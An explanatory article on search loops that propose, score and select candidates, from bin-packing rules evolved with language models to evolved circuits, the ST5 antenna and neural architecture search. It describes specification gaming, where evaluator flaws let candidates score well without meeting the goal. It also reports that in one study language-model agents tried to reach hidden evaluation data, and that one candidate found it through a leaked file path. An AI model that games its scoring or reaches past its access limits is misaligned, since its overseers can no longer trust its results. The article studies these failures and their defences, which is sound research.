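# General-purpose search applied to narrow objectives: from neural architecture search to program evolution with language models

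## What is general and what is narrow in these systems

Some AI systems use a general search method, but each run produces a narrow result. They generate possible solutions, run and score each one, and build new attempts from the better ones. Engineers have evolved electronic circuits and antennas this way, and machine-learning researchers have used the same method to design neural networks. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, a large language model writes the attempts as computer programs. The method works much the same way whatever the subject, and requires little more than a way to write down an attempt and a way to score it. A single run might produce a rule for packing bins or a faster way to multiply matrices.

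### The search loop

The search loop is the cycle of proposing, scoring and selecting candidates. It starts from an objective, which states what the designers want for one task. A candidate is anything the loop tries, such as a program, a circuit or a design, and the search space is the set of all candidates the system can express. A proposer, which may be random mutation, a trained controller or a language model, generates new candidates. An evaluator runs each candidate and returns a score. An evolutionary search is a loop that keeps a population of candidates and varies the better ones. The budget, usually a number of evaluations, determines when the loop stops, and the product is the candidate it finally returns for people to use.

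AlphaEvolve shows how little of this has to change between tasks. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program (typically a naive one) and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system, takes a seed program with the editable blocks marked, a scoring function and a number of iterations. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) calls OpenEvolve a "domain-agnostic engine". Both systems also divide their population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), without a mechanism like this the search converges too early on one idea.

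The evaluator stands in for the designers' objective but can differ from it, and the loop receives only the evaluator's scores. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper that used AlphaEvolve, warns that the system optimizes whatever the scoring code measures.

### Four items and two rules

Bin packing is the task of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of fixed capacity as possible. In the online version, the items arrive one at a time, and the packer must place each one on arrival. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) describes a common approach in which a formula called a priority function scores each bin, and the item goes into the highest-scoring bin with room for it.

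Suppose bins hold 10 units and items of size 3, 8, 2 and 7 arrive in that order. The first-fit rule puts each item in the earliest bin with room, while best fit puts it in the fullest bin with room. Both are old human-made rules, and *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) uses them as baselines for evolved ones. The table shows the bin each rule picks and, in brackets, how full that bin is afterwards.

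| Item | First fit | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | bin 1 (3) | bin 1 (3) |
| 8 | bin 2 (8) | bin 2 (8) |
| 2 | bin 1 (5) | bin 2 (10) |
| 7 | bin 3 (7) | bin 1 (10) |
| Bins used | 3 | 2 |

The rules first differ at the third item. First fit puts the 2 on top of the 3, which leaves no open bin with room for the 7. Best fit puts the 2 in the second bin, filling it exactly, and the 7 then fills the first. Two bins is the best possible result, since the items add up to 20. In code, the rules differ only in the expression for a bin's priority, which is minus the bin's position in the row for first fit and minus its free space for best fit.

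This example can be put in a search loop that starts with first fit as the seed program and scores each candidate by the number of bins it uses, with lower scores being better. First fit uses three bins. One proposal changes the expression to select the emptiest open bin with room, which also takes three bins and so is no improvement. Another selects the fullest open bin with room, uses two bins, and becomes the parent of later candidates. The loop only compares these scores and has no representation of why tight packing helps.

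Four items are weak evidence, though. If the items are 5, 6, 1, 4 and 4, the ranking reverses, because first fit needs two bins and best fit needs three. A designer who wants a rule that works on most days has to score candidates on many sequences, and should then test the winner on sequences that were not used in the search.

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) runs a full-sized version of this task. Its proposers are language-model agents that can run their own experiments between evaluations. Bins hold 150 units, items range from 20 to 100, and the evaluator uses 100 hidden sequences of 120 items each. The search starts from best fit and allows 90 further evaluations, including failed ones. In one run, an agent first measured where best fit wastes space and found that 58 percent of the waste was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item. It then wrote a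 rule that estimates how much of each bin's free space will be wasted and puts the item in the bin where doing so lowers that estimate the most. On the hidden sequences, best fit used 6.55 percent more bins than a theoretical lower bound, and the new rule used 5.39 percent more.

That edit is much cleverer than swapping one expression, but it does the same job in the program, which is to score each bin that has room. The gains also carried over to a standard benchmark that the search had not used, where the final rules averaged 2.9 to 4.1 percent above the bound, depending on the language model, compared with 5.8 percent for best fit.

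### An exploit

In the four-item example, suppose the evaluator counts the bins in use at the end but doesn't check that every item is in one. A program that runs first fit and drops the 7 would then score two, the same as best fit. If it also dropped the 8, it would score one, and a program that packed nothing would score zero, the best possible score. These programs are exploits, meaning that they score well with the evaluator but don't meet the objective. Random edits could find them without any understanding of the evaluator, because deleting a line is one of the easiest mutations, and selection would keep the result.

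The obvious fix is to reject any packing with a missing item. A sturdier one is to have the evaluator place the items instead of the candidate program. In the bin-packing task in *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026), the program only returns a score for each valid bin and the evaluator places the item, so the program cannot drop one. This changes the candidate's access, meaning everything it can read or affect while the evaluator scores it. Designers can also add a reviewer to catch exploits they did not foresee. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, has a second agent read the candidate programs and reject those that exploit the evaluation function, though it can only reject exploits it recognises.

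### The no-free-lunch theorem

Could a search method be general in the strongest sense, better than blind guessing at every problem? Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that it could not. Their set-up has a finite search space $X$ and a finite set $Y$ of possible scores. A problem is any function $f: X \to Y$, so there are $|Y|^{|X|}$ problems. A search algorithm $a$ is a rule that takes the candidates tried so far, with their scores, and names a new one. After $m$ distinct evaluations it has produced an ordered list of $m$ scores, $d^y_m$. Then for any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

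$$\sum_f P(d^y_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d^y_m \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over all possible functions $f$, and $P$ is the probability of obtaining that particular list of scores. It follows that any performance measure based on the scores, such as the best one found so far, has the same average for both algorithms. One of them can be a hill-climber and the other random guessing, or even a method that deliberately heads for worse scores.

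A small example with three candidates (first fit, best fit and the emptiest-bin rule) shows why. If each candidate can score either two or three bins, there are eight possible score tables. If the loop tries best fit and it scores two, four tables remain. First fit scores two in half of them and three in the other half, and so does the emptiest-bin rule. The score of one candidate therefore carries no information about the others, so no policy for choosing the next candidate can help. This also applies to a language model that proposes candidates, at least while it receives only the score from each evaluation. Averaged over every function, including the vast majority that have nothing to do with its prompt, it does no better than guessing.

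Popular versions of the no-free-lunch theorem tend to omit its conditions. The theorem compares algorithms on one fixed search space, counting distinct evaluations and ignoring running time. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, points out that an algorithm's success on the travelling-salesman problem therefore implies nothing about whether it will fail at fitting equations to data, which has a different search space.

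The most important condition of the no-free-lunch theorem is that performance is averaged over all functions. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the same result holds for a smaller set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that any reshuffling of the scores among the candidates yields another function in the set. They consider this unlikely for the problem classes that arise in practice. For example, two packing programs that differ only in a comment place every item identically and get the same score, but many reshufflings would give them different scores and so fall outside the set.

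The No Free Lunch theorem limits what "domain-general" can mean. Wolpert and Macready express an algorithm's expected performance as an inner product between a vector that describes the algorithm and the probability distribution over the problems it meets, so an algorithm does well to the extent that its built-in biases match those problems. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that the theorem's uniform distribution over problems was a tool for proofs, not a recommendation.

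Researchers still disagree about what practitioners should take from this. Wolpert and Macready hold that the existence of structure in real problems does not by itself justify any particular algorithm, because the designer has to know the structure and build it in. McDermott replies that researchers may already have built it in without writing it down. They kept and varied the methods that seemed to work and dropped the others, so a generic method such as hill-climbing with restarts may by now be specialised to "problems of interest", a large and ill-defined set that cuts across application areas. McDermott presents this as a possibility the theorem allows, and thinks it unlikely that any existing algorithm already beats random search in every application area.

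In a modest sense, a search system is domain-general if it does well across the problems that people actually pose, and it can do so because its biases suit them. A language model gets such biases from its training on human text and code. Given a packing rule to improve, it tends to propose other plausible packing rules. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites the no-free-lunch theorem against a much stronger notion of general AI, which covers anything computable. It adds that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already accused Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors, of confusing general with universal intelligence, though he accepted that the theorem constrains any finite system (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence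 complete BS*). The paper's argument against universality is sound, but the modest sense does not require universality.

### Five places to look

A search system can be general or narrow in at least five places.

| Place | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | few bins for one kind of delivery | good results on whatever task comes up |
| Proposer's knowledge | random edits to a formula | a language model trained on text from most fields |
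| Search space | one formula that scores a bin | any program in a full programming language |
| Access | the item's size and each bin's free space | files, network, the evaluator's own code |
| Product | a packing rule | a program that can itself take on new tasks |

The objective, the search space and the proposer can each be general or narrow independently of the others. Peng and colleagues applied the same loop to bin packing, then to job-shop scheduling, and then to finding equations that fit scientific data. The objective was narrow each time, but the search space changed. For the equations, they allowed only expressions with at most 30 nodes and a fixed set of operators. They note that older genetic programming mutates code "without knowledge of what it computes". Using a language model as the proposer adds very broad knowledge to the loop, while the task stays as narrow as before.

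A narrow objective gives the least assurance about what a system can access. Peng and colleagues used only tightly bounded tasks, and they kept the evaluator and its hidden inputs out of the directory where the agents ran their experiments. In an early run on an equation task, a candidate still found the training data through a file path exposed by an error message. The team then limited the feedback on failed evaluations to the type of error and its location, plus a short message when the evaluator itself had rejected the program. In the final runs, agents still tried to reach hidden data, but an audit found no successful attempt. The code ran as an ordinary process on the host machine, without an operating-system sandbox, so the boundary depended on rules and later inspection.

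The product is usually the narrowest part. A packing rule contains only what its few lines express, and none of the proposer's knowledge of history or chemistry. However, four of the 90 final scheduling and packing programs in the same study contained a small search of their own, which tuned the program's parameters when it loaded, within a time limit. Their scores therefore depended on how busy the evaluating machine was.

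### Why the question arose

The distinction matters for comprehensive AI services, a model of advanced AI that Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and that has been debated since. In this model, very capable AI consists of many services, each of which performs a bounded task and delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation, which remains a bounded task even if doing it well requires superhuman knowledge of the world. Automated research and development produces the services, and is itself a set of services that includes developing new ones. Drexler separates development from application, so a translation system need not contain the systems that built it, and the services can have general capability collectively without any single agent having it. As early signs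 of such automation, he lists searches that had found better neural-network architectures and training algorithms. He adds that these searches still depended on people to define the search space, and would for some time.

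## Circuits and antennas designed by evolution

Drexler lists searches for better neural networks as early signs of automated research, but engineers were already running similar loops on physical hardware in the 1990s. The proposers in those loops contained no knowledge of electronics. They randomly flipped bits or changed lengths and angles, and selection kept the changes that scored well. This makes it easier to see what selection can do by itself, since anything clever in the resulting designs must come from the scores or from what people built into the search space.

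### A chip that tells two tones apart

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used evolutionary search to make a chip distinguish a low tone from a high one. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can rewrite. The experiment, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), used a 10-by-10 corner of a 64-by-64 grid. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, apply a logic function to them and pass the result on. A string of 1,800 bits configured all 100 cells, so the search space had $2^{1800}$ candidates.

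The tones were square waves at 1 kHz and 10 kHz. Thompson wanted a steady 5 volts at the output for one of them and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but he provided none, and no components outside the chip. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, and the periods of the tones are about 100,000 times longer. Many people thought that 100 cells could not perform this task.

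The search began with 50 random strings. Each new generation kept the best string unchanged and added 49 offspring of the higher-ranking ones, made by recombining strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. The evaluator loaded every candidate onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. If $i_t$ is the total for burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts, then

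$$\text{fitness} \propto \left| k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t - k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t \right|.$$

A circuit therefore scores well if its average output differs between the tones, whichever tone gives the higher output. Thompson had to choose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ carefully. When both were 1, a circuit that wired the input directly to the output earned a small score, because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two waves, and the search never progressed beyond such circuits. An earlier evaluator that only checked whether the output was above or below the logic threshold had also failed, apparently because it did not reward small improvements.

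The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best one roughly copied the input, and by generation 650 it responded differently to the tones. The waveforms in between would have looked absurd to a digital designer. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped the run at 5,000. It took two to three weeks, at five seconds per candidate.

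### Cells that mattered without a connection

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held cells at a constant output, one after another, and left each one that way if the circuit still performed as well. He could not hold the remaining 32 cells constant without harming performance. Some of them had no wired path through which they could affect the output, yet holding one such cell constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

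This was possible because a logic gate is physically a small group of transistors, which behaves like a clean switch between 0 and 1 only if the designer follows certain rules, such as letting signals loop back only at the ticks of a clock. Human designers accept these rules because they would otherwise have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon on the chip. Thompson's loop scored circuits only on their output voltage, so the circuits didn't have to follow the rules. The timing probably depended on an analogue side effect. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell mention one possible cause, parasitic capacitance, which is the small amount of charge that neighbouring conductors store unintentionally.

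The circuit also depended on temperature. The chip's temperature had varied by about 5°C either side of 31°C during the search, and Thompson found that the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. At 43°C, next to a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the high tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the low tone briefly pulsed upward. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe a stronger dependence in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes, where they write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

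Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip cost it about 7 percent of its fitness. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. Such chips do differ physically, as Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found when they loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four modern FPGAs of the same model. It ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz, a spread of nearly 6 percent. (They had to revive the method because the manufacturer of Thompson's chip had discontinued it, and later FPGAs mostly had secret configuration formats.)

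As a remedy, Thompson proposed changing the evaluator to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He thought this would probably work. The approach is similar to scoring a packing rule on many sequences of items.

### The evolved radio

Thompson's circuit did what he wanted, though in an unusual way. Paul Layzell's oscillator experiment, which he and Jon Bird describe in their paper, had a less welcome result. An oscillator is a circuit that generates a regular wave, and Layzell wanted one that ran at 25 kHz. Designers normally set the frequency with a capacitor. Layzell left capacitors out and gave the search ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, which could connect them in any combination.

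The evaluator took 20 samples of the output, one every 0.1 milliseconds. With $a$ for the average amplitude, $f$ for the average frequency and $k$ for a constant, the score was

$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60 \text{ Hz,} \\[2ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60 \text{ Hz.} \end{cases}$$

The bracketed term is largest when the frequency matches the target. The ratio of the lowest sampled frequency to the highest is 1 for a perfectly steady wave and falls as the frequency varies more.

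Layzell included the amplitude term because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. When he rewarded only oscillation in preliminary runs, the search had nothing to improve on. He therefore rewarded output amplitude even if the output was just noise, which favored circuits that amplified radio signals from nearby PCs. Once a circuit had picked up one of these signals and raised it above 10 millivolts, the frequency meter began to respond, and the second term of the formula began to affect the score.

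The 20 samples covered only two milliseconds, and the radio signals seem to have been steady enough over that time to score well. If a received signal averaged 20 kHz, its frequency would be 80 percent of the target. If its lowest reading were also 80 percent of its highest, its steadiness ratio would be 0.8, and it would earn 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of the maximum for the second term. The score is the same whether the circuit generates the wave or receives it. Layzell had used the 60 Hz cut-off to guard against hum from the 50 Hz mains supply, but he had not anticipated signals from the computers.

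On an oscilloscope, these circuits showed a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. They were exploits, but they also worked as radio receivers. The copper tracks of the circuit board acted as the aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance that such a receiver needs, though nobody had intended either as a component.

The search also produced real oscillators. In 10 of 20 runs, the result came within 1 percent of the target frequency, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some had strange dependencies. A few stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as a path to ground, and failed without it. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could shift the frequency by as much as 30 percent.

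Whitley and colleagues found a similar gap between score and objective when they evolved an oscillator on a modern chip. Their evaluator counted how often the voltage rose past a threshold in one second. The best circuit reached the maximum score with an output that stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals, although people usually want an oscillator's pulses to be evenly spaced.

### An antenna for three satellites

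The same kind of search has also produced hardware that flew in space. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used evolutionary search to design the antennas for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which launched three small satellites on 22 March 2006 to study how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Each satellite weighed about 25 kilograms and had one antenna on top and one underneath.

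The antenna needed a gain of at least 0 decibels from 40 to 80 degrees off its axis, all the way round. This means its signal in those directions had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. It also had to reflect very little power back into the electronics at 8,470 MHz for transmitting and about 7,209 MHz for receiving. It had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide.

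Each candidate was a short program of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "rotate by this angle". The evaluator simulated the resulting antenna and multiplied together its penalties for reflected power and insufficient gain. The team first restricted the search to antennas with four identical arms. According to a NASA document, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, they ran two evolutionary algorithms that encoded designs differently, then built the best antenna from each.

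While these antennas were going through flight tests, the mission moved to a much lower orbit. The antenna now needed a gain of at least −5 decibels within 40 degrees of its axis, which a symmetric four-armed design could not provide because it sends no signal straight up. The engineers switched to a single arm without branches, partly because branching antennas had been hard to build accurately. Since the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, they also added a penalty for gain that varied around the antenna's axis. The team had a new design and a prototype in less than a month.

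The antenna that flew is a single wire with several bends at irregular angles. Linden and colleagues call it organic-looking and doubt that an expert would have drawn it. They tested it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, and it met the requirements. This was a stronger check than another simulation, because the search's scores had all come from the simulator and an antenna that depended on a flaw in the simulator would probably have failed in the chamber.

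The mission had also hired a contractor, who designed a conventional antenna made of four helical wires. On a mock-up of the satellite, two conventional antennas achieved 38 percent efficiency, two evolved antennas achieved 93 percent, and one of each achieved 80 percent. The evolved design took about three person-months of work, compared with about five for the conventional one. Because the comparison covers only one design by one contractor, it is good evidence that the evolved antenna was sound but weak evidence about how evolution compares with antenna engineers in general.

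The ST5 antenna differed from the radio mostly because of its evaluator. The score included terms for the properties the mission needed at each relevant angle and frequency, and the simulator predicted the behaviour of real wires well. People also contributed a good deal of knowledge through the search space. They chose the class of antenna, and changed it when the orbit changed, so random variation only had to find the lengths and angles.

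### Unintended effects in simulators

Nothing in Thompson's search loop represented electromagnetic coupling, and nothing in Layzell's represented radio. Evolution could still build a physical effect into a circuit if random changes made the circuit sensitive to it and the score went up, whether or not the designers considered that effect part of the problem. Thompson's circuits nominally had one input signal, but they could use anything that altered a voltage on the chip.

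A search can exploit unintended effects in simulations as well as in physical hardware, because what programmers write often has consequences they did not intend. Hardware might still be a special case in some respects, since real chips leak and real rooms contain radio waves, whereas a simulated world contains only what its programmers wrote. Bird and Layzell argue that simulated evolution is practically unable to produce a new kind of sensor, because programmers have to specify in advance how the environment can affect a sensor. They are right about the radio, since a simulated circuit cannot receive a signal that nobody has simulated.

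Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots, built from small cells, that Nick Cheney and others evolved to move across simulated ground. To save computing, the physics simulator used fine time steps for robots with many cells and coarse ones for robots with few. The search shrank the robots to just a few cells, which made the steps coarse enough for the lowest cells to sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected this by pushing them up, and each push added energy that a real robot would not have had, so the robots vibrated and slid quickly across the ground. Cheney's team raised the minimum robot size, adjusted the time steps and increased the damping on contact with the ground.

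Robots were never meant to control the step size, but it depended on the size of a robot's body, which the search could change. The circuit-board tracks that became an aerial are a similar case. Programmers can read a simulator's code to find and repair the fault, whereas the exact role of Thompson's unconnected cells remained uncertain.

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising results and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. The collection shows that many laboratories have seen such cases, but not how common they are. They also occur without random mutation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 cases from across machine learning, some involving large language models.

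## Neural architecture search and AutoML-Zero

Neural architecture search uses a search loop to design neural networks. A network's architecture consists of its layers, the connections between them and the operation each layer performs. In image classifiers, the usual operations are convolution, which slides small filters across the image, and pooling, which replaces each patch with its average or maximum. The architecture does not include the weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, so the evaluator has to train each candidate before scoring it, normally by its accuracy on validation images not used in training. Researchers reserve a separate test set for the network that the search produces.

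All this training makes the evaluator slow. Thompson's chip needed five seconds per candidate. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) puts the time at about four hours per candidate on a graphics processor (GPU) for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Much of the field's early work looked for ways to train less.

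### From 800 GPUs to one

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, started the modern wave of this research. Their proposer was a controller, a small neural network that wrote out an architecture one choice at a time. For each layer it chose the height and width of the filters, the number of filters, and which earlier layers to use as inputs. The resulting network trained for 50 passes over 45,000 images, and its accuracy on 5,000 others determined a reward. The controller's parameters $\theta$ then moved in the direction

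$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t\mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k-b),$$

where $m$ is the number of networks in a batch, $a_1,\dots,a_T$ are the choices that define one network, $R_k$ is the reward of network $k$, and $b$ is a moving average of earlier results. If a network beats the average, all its choices become more likely next time, and if it falls short they become less likely. The reward does not show which choice deserved the credit, so the controller needs a great many networks.

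Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that this took two weeks, while *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) reports three to four. The best network misclassified 4.47 percent of the test images, and 3.65 percent after Zoph and Le added 40 filters to every layer by hand. The two best hand-designed networks in their comparison misclassified 3.74 and 3.46 percent. So the search roughly matched human designers, though people had helped by adding the filters and fixing the positions of the two pooling layers.

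Later searches mostly designed a cell, a small block that researchers stack many times in an outer structure of their own. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) applied evolutionary search to the cell space that other researchers had built for the reinforcement-learning system NASNet. Each mutation changed one operation or one connection in a cell. From a population of 100 networks, each cycle drew 25 at random, added a mutated copy of the best one, and discarded the oldest network in the population, however good it was. Real and colleagues suggest that discarding the oldest helps because training is noisy. A mediocre architecture sometimes gets a lucky score, and in an ordinary population it could stay for the whole run and produce many mutated copies. When every network is soon discarded, an architecture lasts only if its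 copies also train well.

The run evaluated 20,000 small networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days. The best, AmoebaNet-A, had a test error of 3.34 percent once enlarged, against 3.41 percent for NASNet's best cell. When Real and colleagues ran each method five times, evolution and reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy, but evolution reached it sooner, and both beat random search. The gains also carried over to ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes that the search had not used. AmoebaNet-A classified 82.8 percent of them correctly, against 81.5 percent for the best hand-designed network of about the same size. Making the network five times larger raised its accuracy to its record of 83.9 percent.

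Pham and colleagues cut the computation needed for the search by about a thousandfold with ENAS, in which candidate architectures share weights. ENAS holds one large graph that contains every architecture in the search space as a subgraph, and each operation in the graph has its own weights. A candidate uses the existing weights of its operations, so it doesn't have to be trained from scratch. ENAS alternates between training the shared weights for one pass through the data, using architectures that the controller samples, and training the controller for a fixed number of steps with the shared weights frozen. At the end it samples several architectures, scores each on one small batch of validation images, and retrains only the best. The search took under half a day on one GPU.

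The scores that take less compute are also less reliable. A shared filter is trained inside many different networks, so a candidate's score depends partly on how well the resulting compromise weights suit it. An architecture that would do well with its own weights can score poorly. Li and Talwalkar found that rankings were unstable even when each network was trained separately but too briefly. Of four architectures from their runs of DARTS, a later method, the one that ranked first after 100 passes through the data ranked last after 600.

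DARTS, which Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, introduced, does without a controller. Choosing between a convolution and a pooling operation is a discrete choice, and gradient descent (the method that trains the weights) needs quantities it can change by small amounts. DARTS therefore puts a blend of all the allowed operations on every connection. On the connection from node $i$ to node $j$, an input $x$ becomes

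$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\exp\bigl(\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\bigr)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal{O}}\exp\bigl(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)}\bigr)}\;o(x),$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of operations and each $\alpha$ is an adjustable number. With just two operations, a convolution at $\alpha=1$ and pooling at $\alpha=0$, the output is 73 percent convolution and 27 percent pooling. The search then looks for the $\alpha$ that minimises the validation loss, given weights $w$ that minimise the training loss:

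$$\min_{\alpha}\;\mathcal{L}_{val}\bigl(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\bigr)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}\mathcal{L}_{train}(w,\alpha).$$

Solving this exactly would mean training the network to completion after every change in $\alpha$, so DARTS approximates $w^*$ with a single training step. When Liu and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ and $w$ alternately on all the data, instead of keeping the validation data separate, the test error was 4.16 percent, worse than random search. After the search, DARTS keeps the strongest operations and deletes the others, so the network that people finally train differs somewhat from the one the search was improving.

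The table gives costs and errors on CIFAR-10. Cutout is a training trick that blanks out a square in each training image.

| Method | How it searches | Search cost (GPU-days) | Test error | Test error with cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, enlarged by hand | reinforcement learning | 11,200–22,400 | 3.65% | – |
| NASNet-A | reinforcement learning on cells | 2,000 | 3.41% | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-A | evolution on cells | 3,150 | 3.34% | 3.12% |
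| ENAS | reinforcement learning, shared weights | 0.5 | 3.54% | 2.89% |
| DARTS | gradient descent | 4 | – | 2.76% |
| Best of 24 random networks | random sampling | 4 | – | 3.29% |

Cutout lowered ENAS's error by 0.65 points and NASNet-A's by 0.76. Both reductions are larger than the gap between any two searched designs in either column.

Transfer to new data was less reliable for language than for images. Liu and colleagues also searched for a cell that predicts the next word on Penn Treebank, a small text dataset. The cell reached a perplexity of 55.7, where lower is better, against 56.0 for the best hand-designed model in their comparison. On WikiText-2, another text dataset, the cell did worse than that model, with a perplexity of 69.6 against 63.3.

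### Random baselines

These papers compared their methods with random choice, but some of the comparisons were weak. Pham and colleagues trained only one random architecture from each search space. Li and Talwalkar gave random search a fair amount of compute. Their simplest version started many random architectures, trained each for one pass through the data, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this. It tested more than 700 architectures in nine GPU-days. Over ten training runs, the winner averaged 3.03 percent error on CIFAR-10, and its best run reached 2.85 percent. ENAS had reported 2.89 percent. DARTS still did better, with 2.78 percent when Li and Talwalkar reran it.

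Li and Talwalkar then combined random sampling with shared weights, which removed the controller from ENAS but kept its fast method of scoring architectures. This averaged 2.85 percent test error on CIFAR-10. On Penn Treebank it reached a perplexity of 55.5, 0.2 points better than DARTS, but a second run with different random seeds reached only 56.5. A full point of difference between two runs of the same method makes the 0.2-point lead over DARTS hard to interpret. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers from leading conferences that introduced new search methods, and found that none supplied everything needed to repeat the search exactly.

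Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, asked a narrower question, which was how much each search strategy added to its own search space. They took eight methods and five sets of images. For each combination they ran the search eight times, drew eight architectures at random from the same space, and trained all of them in the same way. Their measure was the relative improvement

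$$RI = 100\times\frac{Acc_m-Acc_r}{Acc_r},$$

where $Acc_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched architectures and $Acc_r$ that of the random ones. In 13 of the 40 combinations the searched architectures did worse. Only one method, a descendant of DARTS called PDARTS, came out ahead on all five sets, by between 0.2 and 1.2 percent. DARTS itself gained 0.32 percent on CIFAR-10. These gains are small for such a low bar: the baseline is the average random architecture, whereas random search would keep the best of its samples.

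Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space, and the results largely explain why the searches gained so little. The worst network classified 96.18 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and the best 97.56 percent, with an average of 97.03 percent. A perfect search among those 214 would have gained about half a point over picking one at random. Changes to the training recipe, by contrast, changed accuracy by more than three points. Even a deliberately poor list of operations, including 11-by-11 convolutions, lowered the distribution of accuracies by only 0.18 points.

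The designers had settled most of the outcome before any search began. They had decided to build the network as a stack of cells, each taking the outputs of the previous two as input, and had chosen the number of cells and filters and the operations to include. These choices came from years of manual work on image classifiers, and nearly every candidate inherited them. In terms of the no-free-lunch theorem, the bias that suited the problem was mostly in the search space, so the search strategy could add little. Random seeds could then decide the winner. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, the two rankings agreed only moderately (a Kendall correlation of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement). Changing the number of cells moved some architectures by up to 18 places, which is a problem for DARTS because it searches with 8 cells and builds the final network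 with 20.

Search can still be useful, since Real and colleagues' method beat random search in repeated runs under identical conditions. But a low error rate from a search space like this is weak evidence that the search method is good.

### AutoML-Zero

One response to expert-built spaces that leave the search so little to do is to remove the expertise. Esteban Real, who had led the work on AmoebaNet, tried this with another team in *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020). They searched for whole learning algorithms, starting from empty programs. The search space had 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number or taking a sine, and a small memory for numbers, vectors and matrices. It included no layers or gradients.

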